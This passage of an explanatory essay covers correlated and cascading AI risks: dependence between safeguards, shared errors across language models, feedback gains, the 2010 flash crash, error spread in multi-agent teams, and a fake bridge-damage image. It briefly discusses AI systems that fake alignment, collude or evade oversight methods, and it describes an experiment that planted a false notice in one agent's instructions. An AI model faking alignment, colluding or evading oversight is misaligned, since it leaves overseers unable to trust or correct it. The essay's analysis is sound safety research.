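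An analyst could get the same answer from a fault tree by giving forgeries and misreadings their own miss rates, but would have to suspect beforehand that the distinction matters. Bayesian networks also have problems. An event with ten possible causes, each present or absent, needs a table with 1,024 rows. The arrows cannot form a loop, so to represent feedback the analyst has to draw a new copy of the network for each moment. Touzet and colleagues add that the choice of arrows is a strong assumption and hard to validate.

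All three diagrams suit power stations better than AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) points out that engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers with known failure rates, but cannot divide a neural network in this way. An AI system may also fail by a route that the diagram omits. The paper recommends broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. Such bands are sensible, but putting one around each separate estimate is not enough, because a wrong assumption about dependence can shift the combined figure by several orders of magnitude.

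### Dependence in both directions

The experts in the Delphi study gave 18 AI risks an average chance of catastrophe of at least 10% over five years. Suppose each of the 18 has a chance of exactly 10%. If they are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they overlap completely, so that either all of them happen or none does, that chance is 10%, while the chance of all 18 rises from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10%. The expected number of catastrophes is 1.8 in both cases, because dependence changes how likely they are to happen together but not the chance of each one.

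Partial overlap is more realistic. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an unrestrained race between AI developers. Each risk has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe if there is a race and a 2.5% chance if there isn't, so its overall chance is still 10%.

| | At least one catastrophe | Five or more | All 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 85% | 2.8% | 1 in 10¹⁸ |
| Race as a common cause | 49% | 18% | 1 in 73 million |
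| Complete overlap | 10% | 10% | 10% |

With the race as a common cause, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls by almost half, while the chance of five or more rises more than sixfold. An assessor who multiplies probabilities as if the risks were independent would overestimate the first figure and greatly underestimate the second, which matters more for recovery capacity. Dependence can also be negative. If one catastrophe led governments to halt AI development and so prevented others, the chance of at least one could be higher than 85%.

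When several safeguards protect against the same harm, it happens only if all of them fail, so positive dependence between their failures raises the risk. Three safeguards that each fail 1% of the time will all fail together one time in a million if they are independent. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a common cause that disables all three, that cause alone makes the risk one in a thousand. The remaining, independent failures coincide less than one time in a million, so they add almost nothing. Adding a fourth safeguard vulnerable to the same cause would leave the risk at one in a thousand, but halving the share of failures that come from the common cause would halve the risk. Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor.

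Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail together. If a common cause accounted for even a tenth of each safeguard's failures, all ten would fail together 1% of the time. Dung and Mai conclude that a fairly unreliable method can be worth more than a better one if it fails in different circumstances from the rest.

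Attackers can make barriers more likely to fail together, because they look for an input that gets past all of them. They also learn from failed attempts. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a phisher who uses what the first 100 failures revealed to design the next attempt. A model that treats the attempts as independent would underestimate the chance of an eventual breach.

When assessors cannot name a common cause, they can use a *copula*, a function that joins the probability distributions of separate risks into one joint distribution. This lets them estimate each risk separately and then choose how strongly the risks are linked, including in extreme cases. The choice of copula can greatly change the estimated chance of extreme losses occurring together. Suppose losses from cyberattacks and losses from faulty AI advice each exceed their own threshold in one year out of a thousand,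 and the correlation parameter is 0.5. In a year when cyber losses exceed their threshold, the chance that the other losses also exceed theirs is about 5% under the widely used Gaussian copula and about 26% under a t copula with four degrees of freedom, which makes joint extremes more common.

Telling the two apart would require many examples of joint extremes, but AI has only a few years of records, and the systems kept changing during that time. Touzet and colleagues review a proposal to borrow distributions from fields with more data. The assessor then has to judge which field resembles AI closely enough, and there may be no good way to check that judgment.

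### Evidence that AI systems fail together

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. HuggingFace covered 349 models and about 12,000 questions, and Helm covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. On Helm, the models matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. On HuggingFace, the figures were 42% and 13%. One pair with no publicly known connection, a model from Google and one from the AI company Writer, matched on 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

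Errors matched more often between models from the same company or with the same architecture. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even when they had different developers and designs. If this trend continues, replacing a weak checker with a better one will reduce errors but may make the remaining ones more likely to get past both systems. Kim and colleagues also found that a model acting as judge overrates models weaker than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too.

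These percentages do not show how often a second model fails when the first one does, since they cover only questions that both models got wrong. Studies of AI judges come closer to measuring this. They convert the average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, into a number of "effective votes":

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges. Nine judges count as nine independent votes if their errors are uncorrelated, and as one if their errors are perfectly correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 judge configurations to label e-commerce data and found that they were equivalent to about 2.6 votes.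 Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for a family already on the panel. The panel still did better than any of its members, but at the overall correlation of 0.36, the formula has a ceiling of 1/0.36, or about 2.8 votes, no matter how many judges are added.

Copies of one model add even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model forecast about as well as 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent, though the difference is within the margin of error.

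*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports the highest correlation. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. Part of this correlation is built into the measure, because an error is the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models face the same outcomes. A surprising outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, even if they think independently. But surprises cannot explain all of the correlation. Human forecasters on the same platform were much more accurate, so many of the models' shared errors were avoidable. The models tested were from the GPT-4o generation, which is now old.

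*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that whether correlation between models counts as excessive depends partly on how much agreement the researcher expects from independent models, and on which models and questions the study includes. If a question is hard enough to mislead almost any model, agreement on the wrong answer doesn't show that the models share a flaw. But if a company relies on two models to catch each other's mistakes, the hard question is itself a common cause, and the mistake gets through whether or not the models share a flaw. The reason for the agreement still matters when the company looks for a remedy, because a third model will help only if it handles such questions differently.

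In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to find models that do differ. They collected answers from 38 models to open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' answers compress together than apart, after allowing for length and the characters used. Models whose answers had less structure in common also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. By majority vote, panels of five drawn from the most diverse models got 11.4 of every 100 questions wrong, compared with 12.7 for equally capable panels. This reduction of about a tenth is useful but far smaller than independence would provide. Tieman and Markou think the effect is modest partly because today's models have so little diversity.

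All of this evidence comes from questions with known answers, but real safeguards also include people, permissions and spending limits. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) says a key unanswered question is whether the protective layers around AI agents fail independently enough to provide real assurance. It cites one setting in which AI judges' rate of confident errors rose from 1.5% to 7.9% when wrong answers were elaborately written. Such answers resemble the forged invoices in the payment example, because whatever convinces one checker may well convince the next.

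### Methods, data and companies

Dung and Mai study whether methods for aligning AI with human intentions share the same weaknesses. They assess seven methods against seven conditions that could make them fail, such as models that only pretend to be aligned, sudden jumps in capability, and collusion between AI systems. Training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one all fit easily into current practice, but they share almost all their weaknesses. A developer who uses all three therefore has fewer than three independent layers of protection.

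Two of the other methods complement each other better. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a deceptive model but fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, so collusion is not a concern, but a model that becomes deceptive early in training might evade it. Both would still be vulnerable if models behaved well in training but badly in new situations, a weakness that Dung and Mai find in six of the seven methods. Their analysis is theoretical and, as they say, exploratory. It identifies where methods could fail together but does not estimate how likely this is, so it cannot supply the beta factor for a calculation like the one with three barriers.

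Some dangers appear only in combination. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that training data with little effect on its own can become harmful once developers combine it with clean data. A safety team that checks each dataset separately could therefore approve both and still end up with a harmful model. Even if the team accurately estimates that each dataset is almost harmless, adding those estimates does not give an accurate estimate for the pair. The experiments used small models, so it is unclear how far the problem extends to the largest ones.

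Dependence matters to insurers because they count on most customers not claiming at the same time. In November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a report on AI resilience that drew on 50 interviews. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes the report's main distinction. *Concentration* means that many organisations rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption can stop them all. *Correlation* means that separate systems make the same mistakes, without any outage, because they have similar data, designs or decision logic. The report's example of shared dependence comes from outside AI. In 2024, a faulty update to security software disabled about 8.5 million devices.

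A company can reduce concentration by mapping its suppliers and their suppliers, but the map may not show correlation. The report also sorts AI risks into four zones according to how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread. The zones range from limited losses that ordinary insurance can cover to systemic risks whose causes and scale hardly anyone can determine in advance. The report suggests watching for rising premiums and new exclusions as early signs that a risk is becoming unmanageable. It largely reflects one insurer's view, since 36 of the 50 interviewees were Zurich executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study looks for vulnerabilities and does not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost.

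### Are long chains improbable?

Many scenarios of AI catastrophe require a long series of things to go wrong, and critics object that this must make them improbable. If ten stages are independent and each has an even chance of happening, the chance of all ten happening is about one in a thousand. Adding details to a scenario can make it more convincing even though it cannot raise the scenario's probability.

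The usual reply is that the critics multiply the wrong numbers, because the probability of each stage should be its probability *given that all the earlier stages have happened*. Wisakanto and colleagues do this when they multiply the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that harm follows if someone does. A well-known failure of multiplying stage probabilities is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming an even chance at each of six hurdles. Trump won the nomination. A single upset cannot prove a 2% forecast wrong, but a candidate who has cleared four hurdles is probably stronger than expected and has a better than even chance at the fifth.

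Invented numbers for the blackout example in the first section show how much this can matter. The region loses power for more than a week if four things happen:

1. The supplier of the shared forecasting model issues a faulty update.
2. Several grid operators act on the wrong forecasts.
3. Their engineers fail to notice in time.
4. Repair crews cannot restore the supply within a week.

If each of the four stages has a 5% chance and they are independent, the combined chance is 1 in 160,000. But the operators all use the same model, so the second stage is very likely to follow the first, say 90%. The engineers may also be less suspicious when all the forecasts agree, which could raise the third stage to 20%. The fourth stage stays at 5% because the crews do not use the model. The combined chance is then about 1 in 2,200, roughly 70 times higher. The critics are right that a stage with a separate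 cause makes the whole chain less likely, and the scenario's defenders cannot remove that factor just by saying that everything is connected.

The other reply is that there may be many routes to the same outcome. If 20 more independent routes to a long blackout were each as likely as this one, the chance of at least one occurring would be close to 1%. If the routes share causes, that chance is lower, as it was for the 18 risks, even though dependence between the stages of a single route makes the outcome more likely. Anyone who appeals to both correlated stages and numerous routes therefore has to check that the routes do not all share the same cause.

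The objection therefore holds for one detailed scenario in which every stage is necessary and the stages have largely separate causes. The reply holds when an early stage makes the later ones likely, or when the claim concerns a broad outcome with many possible routes. Both methods are easy to abuse. Someone who divides a scenario into 20 stages and gives none of them more than 90% will get a total of at most 12%, even if the outcome is inevitable. Listing 50 independent routes to an outcome and giving each at least 1% produces a total of at least 39%, however far-fetched the routes are.

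The same arithmetic applies to safety cases, the structured, evidence-backed arguments that developers increasingly write to show that an AI system is safe enough to use. If a safety case needs 20 independent claims to be true and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only 36%. Touzet and colleagues warn that simple ways of combining such claims often assume that the claims are independent, which is hard to justify. A critic who rejects a catastrophe scenario merely because it has many steps should be equally doubtful about a safety case with as many claims.

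## Working out whether a disturbance fades or grows

A disturbance can go round a feedback loop many times because the last step leads back to the first, whereas a fault tree or an event tree ends after a fixed number of steps. Suppose that an overloaded AI service drops 1,000 requests, the users send them again, and the extra load makes the service drop another 500. Users resend those 500, and the service drops 250 more. The loop gain, g, is the size of a disturbance after one trip round the loop divided by its size before the trip, which is 0.5 in this example.

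### Loop gain below 1

The total number of dropped requests is 1,000 + 500 + 250 + …, or 1,000 × (1 + g + g² + …). Everything after the initial 1,000 is the whole series over again, multiplied by g. So if T is the total effect and I is the initial effect, T = I + gT, which gives

T = I / (1 − g).

The total effect is 2 times the initial effect at a gain of 0.5, 10 times at 0.9, and 20 times at 0.95. The disturbance fades in all three cases, but shrinking below 1% of its original size takes 7 trips around the loop at a gain of 0.5 and 90 trips at 0.95.

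When the gain is close to 1, a small error in estimating it has a large effect on the forecast. An assessor who puts g at 0.9, give or take 0.05, has to allow for a total of 7 to 20 times the initial effect. If the margin is 0.1, the range runs from 5 times to no limit. Watching the loop for a while gives limited help, because gains that lead to very different outcomes produce fairly similar totals early on. After nine trips, the running total is 6.5 times the initial effect at a gain of 0.9, 8 times at 0.95 and 12.6 times at 1.05. The first total will level off at 10 and the second at 20, while the third will keep growing. Where a trip takes months, as when developers train models on text that earlier models wrote, assessors may not get to see even nine trips.

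The same formula applies when new disturbances keep arriving. If ten new errors enter a loop on every trip and the gain is 0.9, the number in circulation settles at about 100, even though each error fades.

### Dampening feedback

Feedback that dampens a disturbance has a negative gain, as when a thermostat turns the heating down because the room is too warm. With a gain of −0.5, a disturbance of 1,000 leads to a correction of 500, then a rebound of 250, and so on. The formula gives a total of about 667.

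When an amplifying loop and a dampening loop act on the same quantity at the same pace, their gains add. Suppose resent requests give the AI service a gain of 0.9, and a message telling users when to come back contributes −0.4. The net gain is 0.5, so the total is twice the initial effect, instead of ten times without the message. If the message stops working, the total rises fivefold, even though users are no more impatient than before. Someone looking only for amplifying loops would miss this danger, because the change is in the dampening loop.

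Dampening feedback can also be too strong. At a gain of −1.2, a disturbance of 1,000 produces a correction of 1,200, which overshoots and triggers a correction of 1,440 the other way. The same thing happens when a driver oversteers on ice. Delay makes the overshooting worse, because a late correction responds to a situation that has already changed.

### Gains of 1 or more

At a gain of exactly 1, every trip adds as much as the initial effect, so the total grows steadily without limit. Above 1, each trip adds more than the last. A disturbance with a gain of 1.1 doubles about every seven trips and is more than 100 times its original size after 50. The formula for the total applies only when the total is finite, so for a gain of 1.1 it gives a meaningless result of −10.

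Real loops eventually stop growing because they run out of something, such as users to resend requests or systems that still work. Suppose that each failure in a large group of similar systems causes 1.5 others at first, and that each system can fail only once. When a third of them have failed, a third of the potential new failures would hit systems that are already down, so the gain drops to 1. The cascade continues past this point because the most recent failures are still causing new ones, and it ends after about 58% of the systems have failed. That could be far more than the people responsible for repairs can handle.

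### Why identical failures can end differently

A gain of 1.5 is an average, so a particular failure might cause no others or five. Mathematicians describe this kind of spread as a *branching process*, in which each failure independently causes a random number of new ones. The average number of new failures corresponds to the loop gain.

If the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, which is typical when there are many small, independent chances to spread, a failure that causes 1.5 others on average has a 22% chance of causing none. A cascade can also die out later. It dies out only if every branch that the initial failure starts also dies out, so the chance of this, q, satisfies q = e^(−1.5(1 − q)), which gives q ≈ 0.42. About 42% of such cascades therefore die out, most within a round or two, and the other 58% grow until they saturate. Measuring the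 initial failure more carefully would not help predict which will happen, since they all start identically. Five simultaneous failures have only about a 1% chance of all dying out.

When each failure causes fewer than one other on average, that average is also a poor guide to a typical cascade. If it is 0.9, cascades average 10 failures in total, but 41% of them stop at the initial failure. A few very large cascades raise the average total to 10.

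The chance that a cascade dies out also depends on how evenly failures spread. Suppose that the average is still 1.5, but one failure in ten causes 15 others and the rest cause none, as might happen if a few systems served many more customers than the others. About 94% of cascades would then die out. The chance of ten in a row dying out would be more than half, compared with about 1 in 6,000 in the Poisson case. A history of contained failures is therefore weak evidence of safety where a few highly connected systems could cause most of the further failures.

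Groups of AI agents may behave similarly. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, simulated the spread of a false claim among 32 agents that could also reject or correct it. The claim reached seven or more agents in only 20% of runs when the modeled early growth factor was 1.2, and still did so in 5% of runs when it was 0.64.

### Thresholds, dependent networks and chaos

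Some cascades are hard to predict even though chance plays no part in them. In a *threshold cascade*, each member of a group acts once enough of the others have. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) imagined a crowd of 100 people. One will riot unprompted, one will join if one other person is rioting, one will join if two are, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. But if the person who needed one other rioter needs two instead, only one person riots. A survey of average attitudes would not distinguish the two crowds, which differ only in one person's threshold.

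*A Simple Model of Global Cascades on Random Networks* (Watts, 2002) applied the idea to networks in which each member responds to the share of its neighbours that have given way. If the threshold is 18%, a member with five neighbours gives way as soon as one of them does, but a member with six needs two. A small shock can cross the network only if enough of the members that a single neighbour can tip are connected to one another. Adding links first makes large cascades possible by joining up the network, then prevents them because each neighbour becomes a smaller share of the total. Just before there are enough links to prevent large cascades, they are very rare but spread through almost the whole network. Such a network can absorb hundreds of shocks and then collapse after one that is no bigger but hits a different place. To foresee this, an assessor would need to know the individual thresholds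 and links.

Dependence between networks can also make them collapse after less damage. Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, modelled pairs of networks that need each other, such as a power grid and the communication network that controls it. A power station needs a connection to the main body of the grid and a working control computer, and the computer needs power from the station. Losing some stations therefore disables their computers, which cuts off other computers, which disables more stations. In a single random network with an average of four links per member, about 75% of the members have to fail before the main body breaks up. When two such networks depend on each other, random failures of about 39% in one of them are enough, and the collapse is sudden instead of gradual. Testing each network separately would therefore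 lead to a large overestimate of how much damage the pair could survive.

Chaotic systems show *sensitive dependence on starting conditions*, which means that tiny differences at the start keep growing. An assessor who knows every rule and every link in such a system may still be unable to predict far ahead. A simple example is to take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1 − x), and repeat. The gap between two almost equal starting values doubles on average at each step, so a difference of one in a million makes a forecast useless after about 20 steps. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten steps. The values still never leave the range from 0 to 1, so chaos can make the path of a disturbance unpredictable without making the disturbance large.

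Chaos can arise among AI systems that learn from one another, at least in theory and in small simulations. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, cites work in which chaos becomes the norm as the number of learning agents rises. Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of such chaos among the most advanced AI systems. They also discuss *phase transitions*, in which a small change in outside conditions, such as the arrival of new agents, abruptly changes the behavior of the whole system.

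### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. According to the joint report of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, prices were already falling on worries about European debt. The main events of the afternoon, in New York time, were as follows:

- **2:32 p.m.** A mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
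- **2:41 p.m.** High-frequency traders, whose algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second, had bought many of the contracts and now began to sell them. The E-mini fell by more than 5% in the next four and a half minutes.
- **2:45:13 to 2:45:27 p.m.** High-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, and their net purchases came to only about 200.
- **2:45:28 p.m.** An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.
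- **About 2:47 p.m.** The Dow Jones index reached its low, nearly 1,000 points or 9% below the previous day's close.
- **About 3:00 p.m.** Most share prices were back near their earlier levels.

Hammond and colleagues put the loss at roughly $1 trillion in 15 minutes, when trading volume was almost eight times what it had been at the same time the day before.

Selling 9 contracts for every 100 traded would have given the selling program a feedback gain of only 0.09 if every contract had gone straight to a long-term buyer. But the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth, and each resale counted as volume, which made the program sell faster. If each contract changed hands 11 times (an illustrative figure), the gain would have been about 1. This could happen without a malfunction in the program or the traders' algorithms.

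Safeguards inside individual firms then made matters worse. Many firms' systems automatically stopped trading when prices moved too far, which protected each firm but left fewer buyers for everyone else. In individual shares, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their values moments earlier, some at a cent and others at $100,000. The exchange's five-second pause had the opposite effect because it stopped buyers and sellers together. It gave selling pressure time to ease and buyers time to return, although the disruption in individual shares lasted some minutes longer.

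People still disagree about the cause. The regulators emphasised the mutual fund's order, but the exchange's operator, CME Group, objected that the order was a legitimate hedge and made up less than a tenth of trading at the time. Later studies, as Hammond and colleagues describe them, concluded that high-frequency algorithms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing huge orders he intended to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty. But he had switched off his main program shortly before the steepest fall. People may disagree partly because they treat what triggered the crash and what amplified it as one question. If the market's gain was near 1 that afternoon, many different orders could have set off a crash, and preventing any one of them would not have made the market safe.

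Crashes like this are hard to stop because they happen faster than human supervisors can react, and Hammond and colleagues expect more of them as fast AI agents spread. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* describes similar patterns in the electricity market of its smart-grid scenario. For example, herd behaviour among trading agents makes prices volatile, and interactions between different kinds of agents make prices chaotic. The gain of such a market is unknown.

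### Error spread among AI agents

Researchers can measure how errors spread in small teams of AI agents, where language models pass work to one another. Experiments show that later agents sometimes remove errors, but that errors can also compound. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes the compounding that people usually fear, in which one agent makes an unexpected mistake, the next builds on it, and the error grows at every step until the final result is nonsense.

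Errors can accumulate without any amplification. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles eight times in different styles. After each rewrite, they tested how many of ten factual questions about each article the model could still answer from the text. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60%. Losing about 6% of the remaining facts in each rewrite would explain this drop, even if no error led to another. GPT-3.5 is also far weaker than current models.

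Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, studied the spread of a single false claim. They planted an outdated but plausible notice about a data source in the instructions of one agent and ran teams built with six popular frameworks. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams that included a reviewer. A simplified version of their condition for early growth is that an error spreads if βk is greater than δ. Here β is the chance that an agent adopts the error from a colleague in one round, k is the number of colleagues whose messages each agent reads, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the error again. In the fitted models, β was between 0.37 and 0.92, while δ was never above 0.025, so the agents hardly corrected themselves at all. (A one-way chain of agents has no loop, so the condition does not apply to it, but an error can still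 travel its whole length.)

Where an error started made a large difference to how far it spread. In two teams with a central coordinator, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent, while one that began with an ordinary worker reached 10% of agents in one team and 16% in the other. How the error entered probably mattered too. When Xie and colleagues put undisguised false claims into ordinary messages, few or none reached the final product in most settings.

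The experiment by Niu and colleagues shows how a cascade can start fast and then stop. They arranged six copies of the model Grok 4.3 in networks in which each agent had two, four or five neighbours, and planted a false answer in one of them. In the first round, an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 neighbours respectively adopted it. An average of 1.67 would suggest rapid growth, but in the runs that continued to the end, the false answer reached only a third of the other agents. The agents had been told how reliable each source was, and they followed the more reliable one in all 420 decisions. Only two of the six agents had sources weak enough for them to adopt the false answer, so it soon stopped spreading. The experiment therefore confirms that more links expose more agents, but it does not measure how readily agents accept one another's natural mistakes.

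More links do not always increase the spread. Niu and colleagues prove that adding neighbours leaves the early growth factor unchanged if each agent divides a fixed amount of communication among its neighbours and all agents are equally susceptible. Links also let agents check their answers against one another. In an idealised calculation where sources are independent and each is right 65% of the time, an agent needs 16 neighbours for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. Cutting links to contain errors could therefore remove a way of correcting them.

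Some evidence suggests that agents dampen errors. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, passed answers on subjects such as DNA and the Roman Empire through chains of two or three models. In the three-model chains, an index of unsupported claims fell from 0.42 to 0.27. Of the changes traced in individual claims from one model to the next, 55% corrected or weakened a false claim and only 7% made one worse. However, factual accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.9%, partly because later models deleted or wrongly changed true statements.

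However, the order of the models may explain much of the improvement. LLaMA-3-70B's average score, 0.272413, is identical to the average for the last position in the three-model chains, and GPT-5.3's matches the average for the first position, so each model seems to have kept the same position throughout. The index may have fallen because LLaMA makes fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3, rather than because it corrected GPT-5.3's errors. Reversing the order would help distinguish these explanations.

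Deliberate checking gives clearer evidence of dampening. Xie and colleagues added a layer that splits each message into separate claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and sends contradictory ones back for correction. In tests with planted falsehoods, the layer kept the final product clean in 89% to 94% of runs on average, depending on how strictly it checked, compared with 32% when agents were asked to review their own work. The strictest setting used about four and a half times as much text processing per safe result as self-review. When the layer checked claims but did not block the false ones, only 3% of runs stayed clean, about the same as with no protection.

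In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) report that teams of agents working independently amplify errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams with a central coordinator. These figures estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, and are easy to misread as increases in how often tasks fail. On average, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent, though results varied widely between tasks. On financial analysis, a coordinated team cut the failure rate from 65% to 37%, while on a planning game, independent agents raised it from 43% to 83%. Voting does not guarantee an improvement either. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a vote among three copies of an agent protected against the weakest copy but did not clearly beat the best.

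When an error reaches all the agents at once, fewer of them can correct it. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) inserted factual errors into six kinds of agent teams. An error in one agent's input reduced the accuracy of final answers by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. The same error in the input shared by all agents reduced it by 16 to 27 points. This is the common-cause problem again, and it also weakens the dampening feedback, because an agent given the same false information is less likely to object to it.

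Yu and colleagues also tried to predict the spread from the behaviour of individual agents. They measured how strongly each agent's output changed when its input contained an error, then added up the direct effect, the effect passed on once, the effect passed on twice, and so on. This sum is the series 1 + g + g² + … with a separate gain for each link, and it ends because the agents' work has a last step. The method was fairly good at ranking situations by how much an error would change the final output, with a correlation of 0.84 between predicted and actual rankings, where 1 is perfect. It was less reliable at predicting the size of the change, and across ten subject areas the average prediction error was about 25 times larger in the worst area than in the best.

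## How information disruption weakens the response to other dangers

Many of the corrections that limit a crisis depend on information. Controllers stop trains because someone reports a damaged bridge, and residents leave a valley because officials tell them a flood is coming. Information disruption is damage to people's ability to get, check and act on accurate information, so it can weaken these corrections without causing an emergency of its own. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses the term "risk factor" for conditions like this, which make a catastrophe more likely or reduce people's ability to respond to one.

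A response can fail in three ways. In a *false alarm*, people respond to a danger that does not exist. In a *missed alarm*, a real danger produces no warning, or the warning never reaches anyone who can act on it. In *distrust of a true warning*, people receive the warning but ignore it. A rise in false alarms can cause both other failures.

### A warning channel with more false alarms

Suppose an emergency service receives 10,000 reports, of which 1% describe real emergencies (the figures are illustrative). Its staff raise an alert for 90% of the real emergencies and 1% of the other reports. That makes 90 true alerts and 99 false ones, so an alert has about a 48% chance of being real. If convincing fakes raise the false-alarm rate to 10%, there are 990 false alerts and the chance falls to about 8%. The staff still detect 90% of the real emergencies, so measuring only the detection rate would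 not reveal the problem.

The extra alerts also use up capacity. Crews who can check 200 alerts can handle all 189 in the original case and reach 90 of the 100 real emergencies. After the rise there are 1,080 alerts, and crews who check 200 of them at random will reach only about 17 real emergencies.

Distrust can be a sensible reaction to these numbers. When 48% of alerts are real, responding is worthwhile if ignoring a real emergency is more than about twice as bad as responding to an alert. At 8%, ignoring it has to be more than 12 times as bad. Personal experience also encourages distrust, because someone who has received ten alerts has a 42% chance of never having seen a real one, compared with less than 0.2% before the rise.

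An independent check can repair most of the damage. If a second check also catches 90% of real emergencies and wrongly confirms only 1% of false alerts, an alert that passes both has an 89% chance of being real, even with the higher false-alarm rate. But the two checks together catch only 81% of real emergencies. The checks must also be independent, so looking for confirmation online doesn't help if the same fake appears there.

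### The bridge that had not collapsed

On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire in north-west England. A picture then spread on social media that seemed to show severe damage to Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster. *U.K. Rail Disruptions After AI-Generated Image of Bridge Collapse Circulates* (Abo Marq, 2025) reports that Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, learned of the picture at 00:30, stopped all trains over the bridge and sent engineers to inspect it. The bridge was intact, and the line fully reopened at about 02:00. The stoppage affected 32 passenger and freight trains, some as far away as Scotland.

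The harm was small because few passengers were travelling at that hour and sleeper trains run slowly enough to make up lost time. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) reported that Network Rail complained of the cost to taxpayers and the extra work for its frontline teams, but the police did not open an investigation. CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) adds that nobody has verified where the picture came from, and that the use of AI is only suspected.

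The quality of the fake probably mattered little. In *Railways*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Hendy (2025) said that Network Rail had treated the picture like any unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public. This policy makes sense because stopping trains for 90 minutes does much less harm than sending one onto a broken bridge. If an accident would be 10,000 times as harmful as a stoppage (an illustrative ratio), controllers should stop the trains even when a report has only a 1 in 5,000 chance of being true. But the same policy lets almost anyone with a plausible story stop the trains, and the earthquake had made damage to the bridge plausible.

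AI makes such stories easier to produce, so there may be more of them. Suppose fake pictures of ten bridges appeared on one night and two crews had to inspect them all, at an hour and a half each. The inspections would take seven and a half hours, and a bridge that the earthquake had really damaged would wait in the same queue. Hendy lists faster ways of checking, including drivers' reports, security cameras and sensors on the structure. A fake picture cannot change what these record, so they come close to the independent check in the example above.

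False alarms can also put people in danger. In a popular prank, people use AI to add a homeless stranger to a photo of their home, and some of the pictures have led to police call-outs. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025) quotes a New York police department's warning that officers may rush into a house to arrest an intruder who does not exist. During a real disaster, fakes circulate alongside true reports. After a train crash at Adamuz in Spain, a newspaper printed an AI-generated picture of the scene, and a hoax message, which may not have been AI-made, asked the public to come and help. EBU Spotlight's *Dispatch* reports that the regional government had to ask people to stay away.

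### Warnings that get lost

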